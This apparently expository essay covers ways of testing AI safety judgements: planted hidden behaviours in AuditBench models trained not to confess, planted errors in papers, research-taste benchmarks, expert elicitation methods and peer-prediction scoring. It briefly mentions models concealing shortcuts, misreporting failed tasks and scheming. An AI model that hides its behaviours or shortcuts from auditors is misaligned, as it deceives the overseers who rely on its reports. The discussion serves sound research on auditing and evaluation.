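Researchers can test whether auditors can find hidden misbehaviour by building models that misbehave in a known way. For *AuditBench*, Conmy, Bowman and colleagues (2026) made 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a particular country, and trained them not to confess when asked. They then compared how often an AI investigator identified the behaviour when given different tools. The most effective tools used another model to write many varied prompts for the model under investigation.

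Planted behaviours are useful for comparing tools. If one tool finds twice as many of them as another, a lab has a decent reason to prefer it, but much less reason to expect the same success rate on flaws that nobody planted. Conmy and colleagues found that success varied greatly with how they installed the behaviour. Models that learned it from artificial documents were easier to catch than models that learned it from demonstrations, and better training against confessing made them harder still to catch.

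An auditing method's success rate depends partly on how researchers planted the flaw. A flaw that arises by itself might be easier or harder to find than any planted one. A lab can reduce this uncertainty by planting each flaw in several ways and paying most attention to the versions that are hardest to find. If the method works about equally well on all the versions, it is more likely to work on a new one too.

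Labs could also use flaws that arose by accident. For instance, Google's run with the mistaken penalty on written reasoning produced a model that took shortcuts without mentioning them. A lab could give such a model to auditors who don't know about the problem and see whether they find it. These cases are more realistic, but they only include flaws that somebody noticed.

### Planting errors in papers

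*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) reports a similar test of AI reviewers. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71 of the errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, so they missed different errors, which is encouraging given the evidence that language models often make the same mistakes.

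The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. This fits the worry that an AI reviewer can point out a problem in the text but can't assure anyone that nothing is missing. Seven is a small sample, but a safety assessment could easily fail in this way, for example by leaving out an experiment that went badly.

Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which can make a sensitive reviewer useless. Suppose one paper in ten contains a serious error, and a tool catches 90% of these errors but also raises two false alarms per paper. For every 100 papers, it will raise 9 correct alarms and 200 false ones, and people will soon stop reading them.

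*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tests AI systems on 30 papers in astrophysics and machine learning. The systems review a clean copy of each paper and three altered copies. The clean copy reveals false alarms. Each altered copy usually has four errors (one general, one mathematical, one numerical and one in the citations), which range from subtle to blatant. Spreading the errors over three copies keeps each copy closer to a normal paper, since a reviewer who found a dozen mistakes in one paper might reasonably suspect everything in it.

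Planting errors by hand is slow, so *FLAWS* (Shah, 2025) uses language models to insert errors that undermine a paper's main claims, producing 713 test cases. One difficulty was avoiding traces that would give the errors away, such as a sentence that doesn't match the author's style. Another problem is that a model can plant only the kinds of error it can come up with. If similar models insert the errors and look for them, the test will probably leave out the mistakes they all miss.

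Planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones. A researcher who makes a real error believes the mistaken step and usually writes the rest of the paper to fit it. Somebody who plants an error changes a finished paper and may leave passages that contradict the change. A reviewer can then catch the error by looking for inconsistencies, but that won't help with a mistaken assumption that runs through the whole paper. A lab could make the planted case more realistic by introducing the error early, for example as a bug in the data processing, and letting an agent that doesn't know about it finish the study and write it up.

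### Finished research that a model has not seen

Bowkis and colleagues suggest two sources of hard-to-supervise tasks with known answers. One is research that people completed after a model's training data ended. A lab could give an agent the notes, code and meeting records from the first half of a project, then compare the agent's continuation with what the human team did. It could also have people from outside the field work on the project with AI help, and try different ways of dividing and reviewing the work. More finished research would be available for testing weaker models with earlier cutoffs.

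These cases are valuable because nobody designed them as tests, so the difficulties and tempting wrong turns are real. Forecasting unpublished results uses the same idea, but in these cases the agent has to do the research as well as predict its outcome.

A finished project shows only one good way to proceed, which makes other proposals hard to score. In an informal test, researchers showed seven models only the main finding of each of four recent alignment papers and asked them to propose the remaining experiments. With 64 proposals each, the models together recovered all 8 hidden claims from one paper but only 2 of 7 from another. A low score could mean that the models had poor judgement or that they proposed different experiments that would have been just as good.

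Researchers also need to make sure that the model hasn't seen the answer. The same researchers asked the models whether they recognised each paper, and Claude Haiku 4.5 claimed to recognise one that came out two months after the model did. The correct answer was no, so asking models whether they recognise a paper isn't a reliable check. A commenter suggested a better one, in which a model is asked for details of the paper and its answers are compared with the guesses of a model that couldn't have read it.

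Published papers are also a biased sample, because unsuccessful projects rarely get published. An agent that learned from them might come to expect every promising idea to work. An automated lab could avoid this by testing its agents on its own abandoned projects as well as its successes. The published answer may also be wrong, as the replication projects showed, so a lab should prefer findings that others have since confirmed.

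### Tasks that experts can judge but novices cannot

The other source is work that an expert can judge and a novice can't. Suppose novices spot 55% of the faults in a set of statistical analyses and statisticians spot 90%. If novices with an AI assistant spot 75%, the assistant has closed 20/35, or 57%, of the gap. This fraction is again the performance gap recovered, with people in both roles. Researchers can also test whether novices notice when an assistant argues persuasively for a wrong answer.

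The novices stand in for today's experts, and the experts stand in for someone who understands a future system better than anyone does now. How well this substitution works depends on why the novices fail. A novice who lacks knowledge can often look it up or have it explained, and an assistant that helps with this may do very well in the test. Alignment researchers might get a safety assessment wrong because the whole field holds a mistaken belief, and an explanation that relied on the same belief wouldn't help.

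A closer match would be a question on which experts were confident and wrong. Before 2002, for example, many doctors believed that hormone treatment protected women's hearts. Researchers could train a model only on text from before that year, then give the evidence available at the time to the model and to people who don't know the later result. They could then test whether the model and the people become less confident than the doctors were. A model trained without later text would be weaker than current ones. Researchers would also have to include questions on which the old consensus was right, so that an assistant couldn't succeed just by doubting everything.

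## Expert elicitation: turning judgement into measured evidence

Before 2002, doctors who recommended hormones to protect the heart could say how confident they were, but nobody had measured how often doctors with that much confidence were right. Expert elicitation is a structured way to collect and combine experts' judgements, usually as probabilities. In its strictest form, the organisers also test the experts on questions with known answers to get some idea of how reliable each expert's judgements are.

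The organisers of an expert elicitation want to learn something about the world, such as the chance that a dam will fail. They treat the experts as measuring instruments that may be badly calibrated. They don't need a representative sample, and they may give one expert a hundred times the weight of another. A survey, by contrast, describes what a group believes. If 40% of alignment researchers expect a training method to fail, a survey that reports 40% is accurate even if the method works. A vote settles what a group will do, and usually gives every member an equal say.

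### When experts may talk to each other

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method around 1950 to combine the knowledge of several experts without using a committee, where the most senior or most stubborn person can sway everyone else. In a Delphi study the experts never meet, and they usually don't know who else is taking part. Each expert answers a questionnaire and gives reasons. A facilitator sends everybody a summary of the answers and the anonymous arguments, and often asks people with extreme answers to explain them. The experts then revise their estimates. This continues for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop changing, and the facilitator reports the final median.

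Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published an early trial in 1963, in which seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cut American munitions output by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After five questionnaires, the range was 167 to 360. The experts had clearly influenced one another, but nobody could tell whether their estimates had become more accurate, because people may revise in response to a good argument or because they dislike disagreeing with the group.

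Delphi does fairly well where researchers have been able to check it. Gene Rowe and George Wright's 1999 review of the experiments found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate estimates in 12 studies and less accurate in 2. Delphi groups beat ordinary discussion groups in 5 studies and did worse in 1. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi beat other structured procedures.

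The IDEA protocol, which Victoria Hemming and colleagues set out in a 2018 guide, allows the experts to talk, but only between two private estimates. Its name stands for its four steps:

1. Investigate: each expert studies the question alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest, a best guess, and her confidence that the truth lies in that range.
2. Discuss: the experts see everyone's anonymous estimates and talk about them with a facilitator. They compare evidence and clear up ambiguous wording, but they don't try to agree.
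3. Estimate: each expert privately gives a second set of values.
4. Aggregate: the analyst combines the second estimates mathematically.

Experts give ranges with different levels of confidence, so the analyst rescales the ranges to a common level before combining them. Suppose an expert's best guess is 14 and she is 50% sure that the answer lies between 10 and 20. To get an 80% range, the analyst multiplies both distances from the best guess by 80/50, which gives 7.6 to 23.6. This assumes that the distances grow in proportion to her confidence, so it's better to ask for ranges at the common level if experts can manage it. The groups in the SCORE programme that correctly predicted the outcomes of 68% of replications used IDEA.

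The first private estimate protects the experts' independence, which discussion can easily undermine. Jan Lorenz and colleagues showed in 2011 that when students saw one another's answers to factual questions, their estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group didn't become more accurate. Joaquín Navajas and colleagues found in 2018 that discussion could improve accuracy. They asked a live audience of 5,180 people general-knowledge questions, then had them discuss the answers in groups of five. Averaging the answers of four groups was more accurate than averaging thousands of individual answers. The groups hadn't heard each other, so a mistake that spread through one group couldn't spread to the others.

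### Cooke's classical model

Neither Delphi nor IDEA requires the analyst to find out which experts' judgements are reliable. Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, described a way to do this in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). In his "classical model", experts answer both the questions of interest and seed questions from the same field. The analyst knows the answers to the seed questions, or soon will, but the experts don't.

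For every question, each expert gives three values: one that she thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance, and one with a 95% chance. These divide the possible answers into four ranges. If she is well calibrated, the truth should fall in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The analyst counts how often it did and measures the mismatch by

D = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ),

where sᵢ is the share of true answers that fell in range i and pᵢ is the share that should have. Ranges with no answers add nothing. For a calibrated expert and N questions, 2ND roughly follows a standard statistical distribution, the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Her calibration score is the probability that this distribution gives a value at least as large as hers.

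Suppose Ann answers ten seed questions, and 0, 5, 5 and 0 of the true values fall in her four ranges. Then D = 2 × 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.45), or about 0.105, so 2ND is about 2.1. A calibrated expert would do at least this badly 55% of the time, so Ann scores 0.55. Bob's counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3. For each question he was 90% sure that the true value lay between his lowest and highest values, but six of the ten fell outside. His D is 0.6 × ln(0.3/0.05) + 0.4 × ln(0.2/0.45), or about 0.75, so 2ND is about 15 and he scores about 0.002.

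| True answers in each range | What went wrong | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | Very little | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | Ranges slightly too wide, if anything | 0.55 |
| 1, 3, 4, 2 | Ranges somewhat too narrow | 0.31 |
| 0, 1, 8, 1 | Estimates nearly always too low | 0.06 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | Ranges far too narrow | 0.002 |

The third row shows that ten questions reveal little. An expert whose 90% ranges contained only seven of the ten answers still scores 0.31. With 100 questions and the same proportions, her score would be about one in ten million.

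An expert could get a good calibration score by giving enormous ranges, so Cooke also measures how informative her answers are. For one question, this is

ln W + Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/wᵢ),

where wᵢ is the width of range i and W is the width of all four together, which the analyst sets a little wider than the span of everyone's answers. If W runs from 0 to 100, someone who gives 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, while someone who gives 10, 50 and 90 scores only 0.04.

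An expert's weight is her calibration score multiplied by her average informativeness, or zero if her calibration falls below a cutoff. Senior people sometimes get zero weight, which a committee would find hard to agree on. Calibration affects the weights far more than informativeness does, because calibration scores can differ by factors of thousands. If Ann's calibration score were about 300 times Bob's, and his answers were three times as informative as hers, she would still get about 100 times his weight. The analyst then uses these weights to average the experts' probability distributions.

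### Whether the weights help

An alternative is to give every expert equal weight. Simple averages are hard to beat, as the forecasting studies showed, and weights based on ten or so questions may partly reward luck. Cooke's weights nearly always beat equal weights on the seed questions, but that is a poor test because the analyst chose the weights to fit the answers to those questions.

Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, tried a fairer test in 2008. He removed one seed question at a time, set the experts' weights using the rest, and checked the combined forecast against the answer to the removed question. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily happen by chance. Cooke objected that this test is biased against his method. When the analyst removes a question that an expert got badly wrong, her score on the remaining questions rises, so she gets more weight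 in the forecast for the question she got wrong.

Abigail Colson and Cooke published a larger comparison in 2017, covering 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. They set the weights using 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest, for every possible split. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, on a measure that multiplies calibration by informativeness. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this strong would occur about once in a thousand times.

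That is good evidence that the weights contain real information. Cooke has an obvious interest in the result, though the data are public. But the measure hides a trade-off. On questions held out from the weighting, the performance-weighted forecasts had only about 75% of the calibration score of the equal-weighted ones, and won because they were about twice as informative. An engineer choosing the height of a sea wall may reasonably prefer a narrower answer that is slightly less well calibrated. Someone deciding whether to release a dangerous AI model might not, because equal weighting keeps more of the probability in the tails, which worry her most.

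### Ice sheets

Sea level in 2100 is a good subject for elicitation, because cities must build defences long before the outcome is known, and it is hard to model how ice sheets collapse. In 2018 Jonathan Bamber, Cooke and colleagues brought together 22 ice-sheet specialists in two workshops, one in the United States and one in Europe. The experts answered seed questions, then estimated how much the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets would add to sea level under different amounts of warming.

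With 2°C of warming, the weighted median for 2100 was 26 cm, with a 5% chance of more than 81 cm. With 5°C, the median was 51 cm, with a 5% chance of more than 178 cm. When Bamber and colleagues added other causes, such as the expansion of warmer water, the chance of a total rise of more than two metres with 5°C was at least 5%. The experts also judged how strongly the different processes depended on one another. Accounting for this raised the estimates by roughly 15%, so dependencies matter even in a well-run elicitation. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change used the results in its 2021 report, but only for projections in which it had low confidence.

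The seed questions helped show which specialists knew the limits of their knowledge about ice, but not who was right about an Antarctic collapse that nobody has observed. The extreme estimates depend heavily on that collapse, and the experts' views about it weren't independent. A prominent 2016 model study had suggested that Antarctica alone could add more than a metre to sea level by 2100, and everyone in the workshops had probably read it. In 2021, its lead researchers published lower estimates for 2100.

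### What a seed question for alignment would be

A safety assessment contains many numbers that no experiment supplies, such as the chance that ten favourable papers share a false assumption. Experts will have to estimate these, and a developer could use seed questions to decide which experts to rely on. A good seed question draws on the same knowledge as the real question and has a numerical answer that the analyst knows but the experts can't look up.

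AI labs have plenty of results they could ask experts to estimate, such as the percentage of trials in which a model misreported a failed task in an unpublished experiment, or how many of 14 planted behaviours an auditing team found. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) lists auditing games and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) among the safety problems with numerical answers that are easy to check. People would still have to decide which measures matter, and frmsaul thinks it is harder to quantify whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

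The most useful seed questions would probably be ones where experts see a past model's safety test results and estimate how often each kind of misbehaviour occurred in the three months after release. That is close to what they must judge in a safety assessment. But the answers would cover only misbehaviour that somebody eventually noticed. No lab has a list of past models that it knows did or didn't scheme spontaneously, so nobody can directly calibrate an expert's judgement of whether a model is scheming.

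The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives some reason for caution here, since forecasters' accuracy over a few years was almost unrelated to how worried they were about the long run. A lab could test how well experts' weights transfer, at least across small gaps, by setting them using questions about one generation of models and checking whether the same experts are well calibrated about the next.

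AI models could also serve as experts. They can answer hundreds of seed questions in an afternoon, which would largely solve the problem of small samples, provided the answers weren't in their training data. But Cooke's weights don't account for similarity between experts. If a panel had nine copies of one model and one of another, and all ten scored the same, the first model would get 90% of the weight. The analyst would have to treat the nine copies as one expert.

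### TASTE

Developers would like AI models to choose which research to do, which takes research taste. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured it by having researchers judge proposals under a procedure much like IDEA, then testing whether AI models could predict the researchers' preferences.

The study started with 93 proposals people had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, in which fellows spend four months on a safety project. Claude Opus 4.6 worked backwards from these to questions that might have inspired them, such as why defences that score well in tests keep failing against new attacks. It then wrote three new proposals for each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were.

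Four researchers scored the proposals for each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in two pairs, and then each revised their own scores. The two pairs didn't discuss the question with each other, so each pair's scores could be checked against the other's. The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the other pair, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

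| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgements | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues emphasise that agreement rose from 53% for all judgements before discussion to 68% for confident ones afterwards. Discussion didn't raise agreement in general, since the figure for all judgements fell slightly. It seems to have helped researchers recognise when they had a good reason for their preference, though the 68% comes from only 65 comparisons, fewer than a fifth of the total. On the rest, two pairs of experienced researchers agreed no more often than they would have by chance.

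The recorded discussions help explain why. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A conversation can fix both problems. But 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from different views on how to weigh importance, novelty and tractability. An experiment might settle the disagreements about facts, but probably not those about how to weigh the criteria.

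To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. They included proposals for different questions and let no proposal appear in more than ten pairs. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. One researcher's preferences determined the correct answers for 38 of the pairs.

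The human score of 77% is an estimate, because often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. Suppose proposal X is labelled as better than proposal Y. Baig and colleagues took a score for X from a randomly chosen researcher who hadn't discussed X with the person who supplied the label. They did the same for Y, and counted a match if X scored higher. After leaving out seven pairs that produced only ties, they found 77% agreement. Removing different pairs to enforce the limit of ten would have given between 70% and 82%. The usual method, which compares only researchers who scored both proposals, gives 83%, but it covers just 50 pairs.

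Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and the best, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%. With 92 pairs, that is barely distinguishable from guessing. If 19 models had guessed independently, the best of them would have scored about 60% on average. Fable 5 may have been doing more than guessing, since its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and by the same amount when it had to score proposals one at a time.

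It also got 69% on the 74 pairs that compared proposals for different questions. That implies it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs written for the same question, which is much worse than guessing. This is probably because models favoured whichever proposal answered the question more directly, although they were instructed not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models improved by 17 percentage points on these same-question pairs. It looks like developers could fix this fault, which might bring a model fairly close to the human figure.

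Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on TASTE, even though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

A fair criticism of TASTE is that it may measure first impressions more than considered judgement, because neither the people nor the models had enough time. Researchers had 90 minutes alone to judge 15 proposals and 60 minutes to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. A supervisor deciding how two people should spend four months would normally read some of the earlier work first. The models typically produced a few hundred to a few thousand tokens (words or parts of words).

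The comparison also favours the people, because they had talked to a colleague and the models hadn't. Confident researchers agreed about proposals for different questions that they had scored at least two points apart only 59% of the time before discussion, and 79% after. The models did worse than researchers who had discussed the proposals in pairs, but nobody has shown that they do worse than a researcher working alone.

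### Citations, later papers and experimental results

Taste can also be measured against what happens to research afterwards. *TastyBench* (2025) ranks 38 papers from early 2024 on improving language models with reinforcement learning by how quickly they gained citations over the next 15 months. Models read a summary of each paper's idea, without the results, and picked one from each pair. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all predicted the ranking poorly, even when the prompt said that only citations mattered.

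Using citations avoids relying on a few researchers' opinions, but citations may reflect a famous author or a large computing budget as much as a good idea. All 38 papers had been published and cited at least 20 times, so the test can't show whether a model recognises an idea that will fail. Nobody tried the task on people. *TastyBench* acknowledges all of these problems. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the low scores it reports are weak evidence of how current models would do.

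*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by AI models, based on the literature up to 2025, with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the researchers' broad directions but were much worse at matching their specific approaches. A mismatch may not be a mistake, since a model with better taste would also score badly if it proposed something else while the whole field chased a fashionable idea.

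Models look much better when experiments supply the answer. In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn gave models and 24 human experts the same AI research problems. A separate agent wrote the code, so participants only had to choose experiments and interpret the results. The best expert on each task needed 2.3 times as much compute as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach a given score (error range 1.15 to 4.37). But the tasks were deliberately easy to check, and the problem was fixed in advance. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar division in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading researcher had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

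The pattern fits the view that models learn taste quickly where they can learn it from outcomes and slowly elsewhere. It could also arise because the labels in TASTE contain so much personal preference that even a model with excellent judgement couldn't predict them well. TASTE can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody has carried out the proposals.

### When agreement is evidence of truth

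Suppose two researchers each choose the better of two proposals with probability a, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)².

If two judges agree 68% of the time, each could be right 80% of the time, and if they agree 77% of the time, each could be right about 87% of the time. So moderate agreement could come from quite good judges. But judges who are right only 20% or 13% of the time would agree just as often, and these estimates no longer apply if the judges' mistakes are correlated. Two researchers who both prefer proposals that resemble famous papers will agree often, whether or not such proposals lead to better research.

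Agreement among experts is much stronger evidence if they reached their views separately and have done well on similar questions. The researchers in TASTE were only partly independent. The two pairs worked apart, but the ten researchers came from just two organisations, and the rubric encouraged them to aim for preferences that "an experienced AI alignment researcher in that domain would agree with". Nobody has tested these researchers on proposals with known results. The closest evidence is discouraging, because the researchers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues picked the more successful of two ideas only about half the time.

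Chenglei Si and colleagues found that opinions about an idea can also change once somebody tries it. In 2024, researchers rated ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from human experts. In a follow-up, 43 researchers each spent over 100 hours carrying out either a model's idea or a human expert's, and other researchers reviewed the resulting papers without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ones, and on many measures the human ideas then scored higher. Even if reviewers had agreed perfectly about the original proposals, they could have been wrong about which would work.

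A model trained to match such judgements would learn whatever makes them predictable, including both real knowledge about research and the researchers' shared habits. Baig and colleagues saw a hint of this when they showed models examples of earlier preferences. The models often relied on simple rules, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher liked. Because one person supplied 38 of the 92 labels, a model could do much better by learning her preferences. The early AI systems in SCORE are another reason for caution, because they learned from experts' ratings but couldn't predict replication.

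Even a perfect judge would score below 100% against imperfect labels. If 80% of the labels in TASTE were right, a model that always chose the better proposal would score 80%, while one that copied the researchers' mistakes could score 100%. TASTE can therefore help identify a model with bad judgement, but as scores rise, it becomes less useful for telling good judgement from imitation.

A developer could get past this by carrying out some of the proposals. Before the work began, researchers and models would give 5%, 50% and 95% values for measurable results, such as how much a new defence reduces successful attacks. The finished projects would serve as seed questions, and the developer could weight the judges by their performance on them when choosing among the remaining proposals. The fellowship allows up to $15,000 a month for computing, so ten four-month projects would cost up to $600,000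 plus salaries, and perhaps much less if agents did the work. The projects should be a random sample, because testing only the ideas the judges liked would not show which ideas they had wrongly rejected.

This would measure who can predict results, but it wouldn't settle whether a result was worth having, the question behind about a fifth of the researchers' disagreements. Some of the most important proposals, such as a method for deciding how much risk is acceptable, would also never produce a number to check.

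## Scoring judgements when no answer will ever be known

A lab can test some judgements by doing the research, but it will never learn whether others were right. Suppose it asks twenty researchers how likely it is that ten favourable papers share a false assumption. If it pays everyone a flat fee, someone who answers in ten seconds earns as much as someone who spends a day reading the papers. The lab can't use the Brier score or other proper scoring rules to reward better answers, because they require a known outcome. Since the early 2000s, economists and psychologists have designed scoring methods that compare each person's answer with other people's instead.

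### Peer prediction

The obvious approach, paying people for agreeing, discourages them from reporting anything unusual. Suppose that one paper in ten has a serious flaw, that reviewers notice 60% of these flaws, and that they wrongly see a flaw in 5% of sound papers. When a reviewer thinks she has found a flaw, there is only a 36% chance that a second reviewer will report one too, so she would usually earn more by keeping quiet.

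In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) proposed a solution called peer prediction. The reviewer reports what she found. The organiser works out what her report implies about the second reviewer's report, then scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule. In the example, "flaw" counts as a 36% forecast that the second reviewer will report a flaw, and "no flaw" counts as a 7% forecast. Lower Brier scores are better, so a reviewer who has found a flaw should report it, because her expected score is 0.23 if she does and 0.32 if she hides it. Honesty is a Nash equilibrium, so nobody can gain by lying if everyone else is honest.

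Deliberati's *Information Elicitation Mechanisms* notes that a group could also settle into other equilibria, such as always giving the same answer. If all the reviewers said "no flaw" without reading anything, each would score 0.006, while honest reviewers average 0.086. Deliberati suggests that one participant whom everybody knows to be scrupulously honest may be enough to prevent this.

The organiser must also know the 10%, 60% and 5% in advance to turn reports into forecasts, but nobody has such figures for most questions in a safety assessment.

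### The Bayesian truth serum

Dražen Prelec, a behavioural scientist at MIT, removed this second requirement in 2004 with a method he called the Bayesian truth serum. Each person answers a multiple-choice question and predicts what share of people will choose each answer. Someone who chose answer k scores

ln(xₖ/ȳₖ) + α Σⱼ xⱼ ln(yⱼ/xⱼ),

where xⱼ is the share of people who chose answer j, yⱼ is the share she predicted, and ȳⱼ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for that answer. The first term is positive if her answer was more common than people predicted. The second term, which adds up over all the possible answers, rewards accurate predictions and is zero for a perfect one. The organiser chooses α, a positive number that sets how much the predictions count.

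Suppose a hundred researchers say whether a safety argument has a serious gap. Thirty say yes, and each of them predicts that 25% will say yes. The other seventy say no and predict that 15% will say yes. The geometric mean of the predictions for "yes" is 17.5%, so those who said yes get ln(0.30/0.175), or 0.54, for their answer. With α = 1, the full scores are:

| | Said yes (30 people) | Said no (70 people) |
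|---|---|---|
| Score for the answer | 0.54 | −0.16 |
| Score for the prediction | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Total | 0.53 | −0.23 |

The method works because people treat their own opinion as some evidence about other people's. A researcher who sees a gap expects 25% to agree with her, but she expects the average prediction to be only about 17.5%, because most people won't have seen the gap and will predict 15%. So she expects "yes" to be more common than predicted. A researcher who sees no gap expects 85% to say no and the average prediction for "no" to be 83.5%, so he does best by saying no. Prelec proved that under certain assumptions honesty is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives the answers higher scores.

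In 2012 Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec used the method to survey about 2,000 psychologists on their own research practices. They told some respondents that the size of a charity donation would depend on how truthful their answers were. In this group 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others. Nobody could check the admissions, but the higher figure is probably closer to the truth, since few people would falsely confess to fraud.

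### The surprisingly popular answer

The truth serum scores individuals, while *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses the same comparison to choose a group's answer. The researchers asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, probably because it is a large, famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. According to RetailWire, McCoy said that only a third of a group of MIT students got it right. Weighting answers by confidence didn't help, because both sides were about equally confident.

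The predictions did help. People who said yes thought nearly everyone would agree with them, while people who said no expected to be in the minority. "No" therefore got more votes than people had predicted, which made it the "surprisingly popular" answer.

To see why this should work, suppose everyone knows that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would say yes if it weren't. Nobody is certain which is true, so the average prediction falls between 60% and 90%. If 60% say yes, that is fewer than predicted, so the right answer is no, even though most people said yes.

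Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items with known answers, covering state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21% fewer errors than majority voting overall, 48% fewer on state capitals and 14% fewer on general knowledge.

The art results are the most relevant to reviewing research. For an artwork worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. They all knew that expensive works are rare, and a vote counts that shared knowledge once for every voter. Reviewers who know that serious flaws are rare could outvote a correct minority in the same way. The surprisingly popular rule effectively lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%. In the safety argument example, the rule would select the answer that there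 is a gap, although only 30% of the researchers saw one.

However, the rule could also favour a mistaken belief that was more common than people realised. The proof excludes this case with the assumption that people know how common each answer would be if it were true and if it were false. This assumption is roughly plausible for state capitals, but much less so for whether a new kind of AI model is scheming. Prelec and colleagues also point out that the answer that best fits the available evidence may be wrong if that evidence is misleading.

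### Reciprocal scoring

Forecasts of numbers need a slightly different method. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed dividing skilled forecasters into two teams that can't communicate and paying each forecaster based on how close her forecast is to the other team's median. If she expects the other team to research the question carefully and report what it believes, her best strategy is to do the same.

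This method also has lazy equilibria. Suppose the question is how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Everyone could guess zero, or copy the first figure from an internet search, and they would all win the prize. Karger and colleagues show that, in a simple model, one forecaster who is known to work hard can rule out these equilibria, provided that everyone who works hard expects to reach the same answer.

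They also tested the method on 1,284 people, who answered ten questions about things like the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases later that month. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another for coming close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third could win only by lottery. The table gives each group's median error on a standardised scale, where lower is better.

| What the prize depended on | Median error |
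|---|---|
| Chance | −0.34 |
| Closeness to the superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Closeness to the actual outcome | −0.53 |

Reciprocal scoring did almost as well as scoring against the truth, though it did slightly worse on a second measure that used people's full range of estimates. This is good evidence that the method can motivate people to make an effort. But Karger and colleagues had offered the superforecasters prizes for predicting the actual outcomes, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when both sides are only trying to predict each other.

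A second study came closer to that situation. In summer 2020, two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters estimated how many American COVID-19 deaths each of 13 policies would prevent. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for 2020. Nobody can know the true effects, but the forecasters also predicted total deaths without new policies. Their median forecast was 280,000 for 2020 and about 110,000 for 2021. The official counts were about 379,000 for 2020 and 317,000 for the first nine months of 2021. The ranking may still have been good, but the teams had access to the same published models and news, so their agreement is only modest evidence that it was.

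The method also discourages people from using knowledge that the other team lacks. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams to reduce this problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of information, there is a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. Large teams don't help someone who has noticed a problem in a safety argument that nobody else is likely to notice. She would score higher by predicting that the other team will miss it. The truth serum is better here because it can reward a minority answer that is more common than people expected.

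In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend reciprocal scoring for long-range questions about catastrophes. The organisers would have to choose whose forecasts participants should predict, and that choice could decide the answer. In the persuasion tournament, a participant paid to match the superforecasters should have put the risk of extinction at 1%, or at 6% if paid to match the experts.

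### Copies that share a mistake

The guarantees for the truth serum and the surprisingly popular rule depend on three assumptions:

- The respondents share a common prior. Before forming their own opinions, they would agree on how likely each answer is to be true and how many people would choose each answer in each case.
- There are enough respondents for the actual shares to be close to what the theory expects, and for no one person to affect them much.
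- Their errors are not coordinated. Once the true answer is fixed, one person's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely.

Copies of one AI model violate the last assumption. Suppose a hundred reviewers judge whether a test would catch a scheming model, and seventy of them are copies. It wouldn't, but the copies all make the same mistake and say yes. Each copy predicts that 60% of reviewers will say yes. The other thirty reviewers correctly say no and predict an even split. The average prediction for "yes" is 57% and the actual share is 70%, so the wrong answer is surprisingly popular. Under the truth serum with α = 1, each copy scores 0.19 and each correct reviewer scores −0.44.

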